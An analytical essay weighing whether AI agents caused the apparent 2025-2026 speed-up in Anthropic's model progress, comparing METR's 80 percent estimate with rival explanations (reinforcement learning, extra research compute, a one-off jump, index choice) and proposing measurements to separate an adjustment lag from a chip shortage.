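Anthropic's index, the AECI, began to rise faster in about October 2025. Claude already wrote much of the company's code by then, but by Anthropic's own measure it still led less than 1 percent of research and development in February 2026. When Anthropic described the acceleration in the spring, it credited advances by its human researchers. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its guess of 80 percent applies only to the present.

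METR fits one straight line to the whole year, which is a little odd because the main cause of its steepness is supposed to have changed partway through. It seems more likely that progress kept getting faster during the year, with too few models to show it, than that the earlier causes happened to fade just as AI's contribution grew. dprkay leans toward the first explanation, guessing that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

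Some of the rise may also have been a single jump. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the models before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus series. A lab that trains an unusually large model gets a better score even if its researchers work no faster, and progress may return to a slower pace afterward.

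Anthropic's unreleased models are the best evidence that the apparent acceleration was more than a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that the public models could fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but the internal models kept improving too fast for that. Including them raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (a document published with a new model). When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still about 1.6 times the earlier one. A jump can therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it.

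Noise is also unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. Two of the internal models appear to be variants of public models released on the same dates, and each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of about 29 points a year. The old trend was about 15 points a year, so the faster pace adds about 14 points over a full year. Differences between variants could easily obscure the month in which the acceleration began, but they are too small to produce a 14-point gap.

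### OpenAI's earlier speed-up

Anthropic's acceleration looks less unusual beside OpenAI's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, compares the two labs using Epoch AI's public index. The industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change at that time. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025.

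Each of these labs therefore seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later at Anthropic.

This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, although the timing fits somewhat poorly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the big gains would have to have come only after the company trained models this way on a much larger scale. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still guessed that AI now causes most of the acceleration. But if a new training method doubled the pace in October 2025, AI would only have to be the reason the pace stayed high or rose further.

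OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents in 2026, so if agents speed up research without much delay, the company's models should now be improving faster than they did in 2025. The public index doesn't show a second speed-up. This is only weak evidence of a lag or a shortage of chips, because OpenAI's researchers used agents modestly until the start of the year and the index leaves out the company's unreleased models. Naam also found that the length of task AI can complete inside OpenAI grew more slowly than expected from June to October, which supports the same explanations.

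The comparison also shows why an industry-wide trend can mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Similarly, the best score in the industry can start to rise faster just because a lab that was already improving quickly takes the lead.

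### Steady growth at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index had risen steadily, by about 0.1 points a month, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. DeepMind and Anthropic measure progress on different scales, so only the change in each lab's growth rate can be compared. DeepMind's progress continued at about its old rate, while Anthropic's was 1.9 times its old rate.

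This is weaker evidence for an adjustment lag or a compute bottleneck than it first appears. DeepMind seems to have automated most of its coding without getting faster, but agents produced only 11.9 percent of its code changes in September. If those changes made up 11.9 percent of all research work and agents now did them instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.14 times as fast, which would be very hard to see in an index. AI also saves some time on the other changes, but one would expect a small overall gain at this stage even without an adjustment lag.

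One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above DeepMind's trend. The company credited more computing power and more organizational investment. The first explanation fits the view that chips determine how fast AI improves. "Organizational investment" could mean that teams had reorganized around AI, in which case Argon's score might be an early gain of the kind the J-curve predicts. It could also just mean more staff and clearer priorities.

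In an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered. He may also have been counting work such as generating training data, which could have improved DeepMind's models for years without changing the trend. The interview includes no measured speed-up to compare with the index, so the October figures are better evidence about the pace of progress.

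### How much the choice of index matters

Some of the gap between the labs may come from how they measure progress. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate for the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so shared tests miss some of its real gains.

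*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes its models more for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Internal and public results are also hard to combine, because few models and tests appear in both. A lab that chose different but equally reasonable benchmarks could get a noticeably different score for the same model.

All these indices favour tasks with clear answers, where agents do best. An index could therefore rise quickly while models' research judgement improves much more slowly.

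Even so, measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Anthropic and DeepMind. Anthropic had delegated more of its work to agents and also had the larger measured speed-up. Two labs are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what people who expect little delay would predict.

### How much of the acceleration came from chips

Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration in AI progress to AI itself. If Anthropic added research compute as agents made its researchers faster, the extra chips caused some of that acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but Tadepalli points out that the compute used for experiments may still have grown faster.

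His calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by *K* and the lab responds by raising research compute to *K*^*x* times what it would otherwise have been. AI's share of the combined effect is then:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × *x*)

Tadepalli assumes that a well-run lab raises both inputs in proportion, so *x* is 1 and AI's share is 55 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, attributes 44 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI (55 percent of METR's 80 percent), 36 percent to research compute, and 20 percent to something else.

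The table shows how the answer changes if the lab adds fewer chips. The last two columns assume that algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress.

| *x* | AI's share of the whole acceleration | Labour uplift needed | Research compute relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra chips) | 80% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
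| 1 (chips keep up with labour) | 44% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Extra chips make the acceleration more plausible because researchers' speed doesn't have to increase as much. Researchers would have to work more than five times as fast with no extra chips, but only two and a half times as fast if chips keep up with labour.

METR's interviews give the argument some support. One Anthropic researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The second comment is also some of the most direct evidence about the adjustment lag. For this researcher, at least, the tools for writing code were already good enough that coding no longer held up the work.

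The main weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what Anthropic ought to have done. With *x* equal to 1, the company would have had two and a half times as much research compute as on its previous trend. If its research compute used to triple every year, that means 7.5-fold growth in the past year. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, so it would have needed to move many chips away from training and serving paying customers. If research compute quadrupled instead of tripling, the same calculation attributes about 69 percent of the acceleration to AI, which is much closer to METR's 80 percent.

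Tadepalli acknowledges that extra chips probably cost more as a lab buys more of them. He calculates that AI would account for 80 percent of the combined effect only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. That corresponds to *x* of about 0.3, so AI would still account for only 64 percent of the whole acceleration. He also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move its chips, and says he would be "shocked" if frontier labs weren't constantly thinking about how to allocate them. He responds to the objection that labour may matter far more than Greenblatt assumes by arguing that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which would be strange if staff contributed nine-tenths of progress.

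The disagreement is partly about which gains count as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought chips because agents had made experiments more worthwhile, it would have bought fewer without the agents, so AI caused the whole gain. But if a government had frozen the company's research compute, only the part due to labour would have remained. Tadepalli is asking how much would remain under such a freeze, since he thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute. As for delay, chips may have been a complementary investment that Anthropic was able to make within a year.

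### What the acceleration says about bottlenecks

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson takes the opposite view of the facts, saying that labour has grown faster but compute has not, and that progress still roughly doubled. If he is right, this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which more labour achieves almost nothing unless compute keeps up.

The margin is narrower than his wording suggests. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour can make algorithms improve at most twice as fast. If AI raised overall progress to 1.7 times its old rate, and algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress, then algorithms must be improving about 2.1 times as fast, just over that limit. If AI's share of the acceleration is only 44 percent, it raised overall progress to about 1.4 times the old rate, and algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times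 as fast. Under this formula, a fourfold labour uplift would be enough for that. METR's result therefore counts against a strong bottleneck, but Tadepalli's reattribution would make one consistent with the evidence again.

Davidson updates only slightly on this point. He had always thought compute was more likely to become a bottleneck later, when labour had grown much more. Progress could also slow if it depends on algorithms that help only large models. He thinks progress may still fail to keep accelerating after AI takes over research, but even then he expects it to be two to three times as fast as before.

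He also points out that if AI didn't cause the speed-up and research effort hasn't grown much, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as the success of reinforcement learning. Each unit of effort then achieves more than people thought, so agents that add effort later will have a larger effect. If a new training method caused the speed-up, there is therefore less evidence that agents have already helped much, but a slightly stronger case that they could.

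### Why code counts and staff surveys mislead

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer and METR's figure of 1.9 measure very different things. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates what the eightfold rise implies for researchers. Assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, he finds a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone in every standard economic model he tries. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

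How much extra code raises research output depends heavily on the code's quality. Suppose, as a simple model, that research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). With other work unchanged, eight times as much code doubles output. But if the average line is only a quarter as useful as before, the lab has twice as much useful code, and output rises by 26 percent. A fall that large is quite likely, given how much low-value code agents produce, and it wouldn't show up in a count of lines.

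Surveys of staff have other problems. In a May 2026 review, METR criticized how Anthropic had used one in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

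That sort of mistake can matter in a small survey. If none of 20 respondents thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, the true share of staff who think so could still be as high as 14 percent. A single "yes" would raise that limit to about 22 percent.

METR also objected that the report focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before then. A survey that asks only whether a model can replace someone would miss this speed-up. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published.

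Even an accurate survey would measure labour uplift, which affects progress only indirectly. Using Greenblatt's exponents and assuming that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. The twelvefold uplift that some Anthropic staff report informally would make it nearly 3 times as fast, the top of the range METR considers plausible. Progress hasn't reached that pace. This could be because ideas are getting harder to find, but it is at least as likely that the staff overestimate how much agents help them.

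### Measurements that could separate a lag from a shortage of chips

An index can show that progress hasn't sped up, but not why. A lab could find out more by randomly choosing some teams to get extra chips and others to get better tools and training for the same agents. The difference in useful results between the two groups would show which input was scarcer.

The table gives the expected gains at a lab where agents have already multiplied effective labour by four.

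| Change | Elasticity 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much experiment compute | +67% | +37% |
| Better tools and training that double effective labour | +11% | +46% |

If chips are a strong bottleneck, the first change is worth six times as much as the second. If the main problem is that the lab has been slow to reorganize, the second change should produce large gains without more chips. Each team's useful findings are few and hard to count, but a lab with dozens of teams could probably detect a difference this large within a few months.

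A lab could also record how many hours researchers spend waiting for experiments and how many they spend explaining tasks to agents and repairing the results. Comparing the waiting time with how busy the chips are would show whether the lab is short of computing power or schedules it poorly. If teams that keep using the same model spend less time repairing agents' work as they gain experience, they are working through an adjustment lag.

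How a lab divides its research budget is also evidence of how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. If they substitute easily, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, compute's share of the value of all research inputs stays the same as agents add labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, that share rises from 50 to 80 percent when labour grows fourfold. To distinguish these cases, the lab would have to count the chips that run agents as labour and the chips that run experiments as compute.

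Measuring the benefit directly would require labs to report improvements in algorithms separately from growth in training compute, and to include unreleased models in both. They could publish most of this without revealing much to competitors. For example, Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement between Tadepalli and Davidson by stating by what factor its research compute has grown each year since 2023, without saying how many chips it has or what it uses them for.
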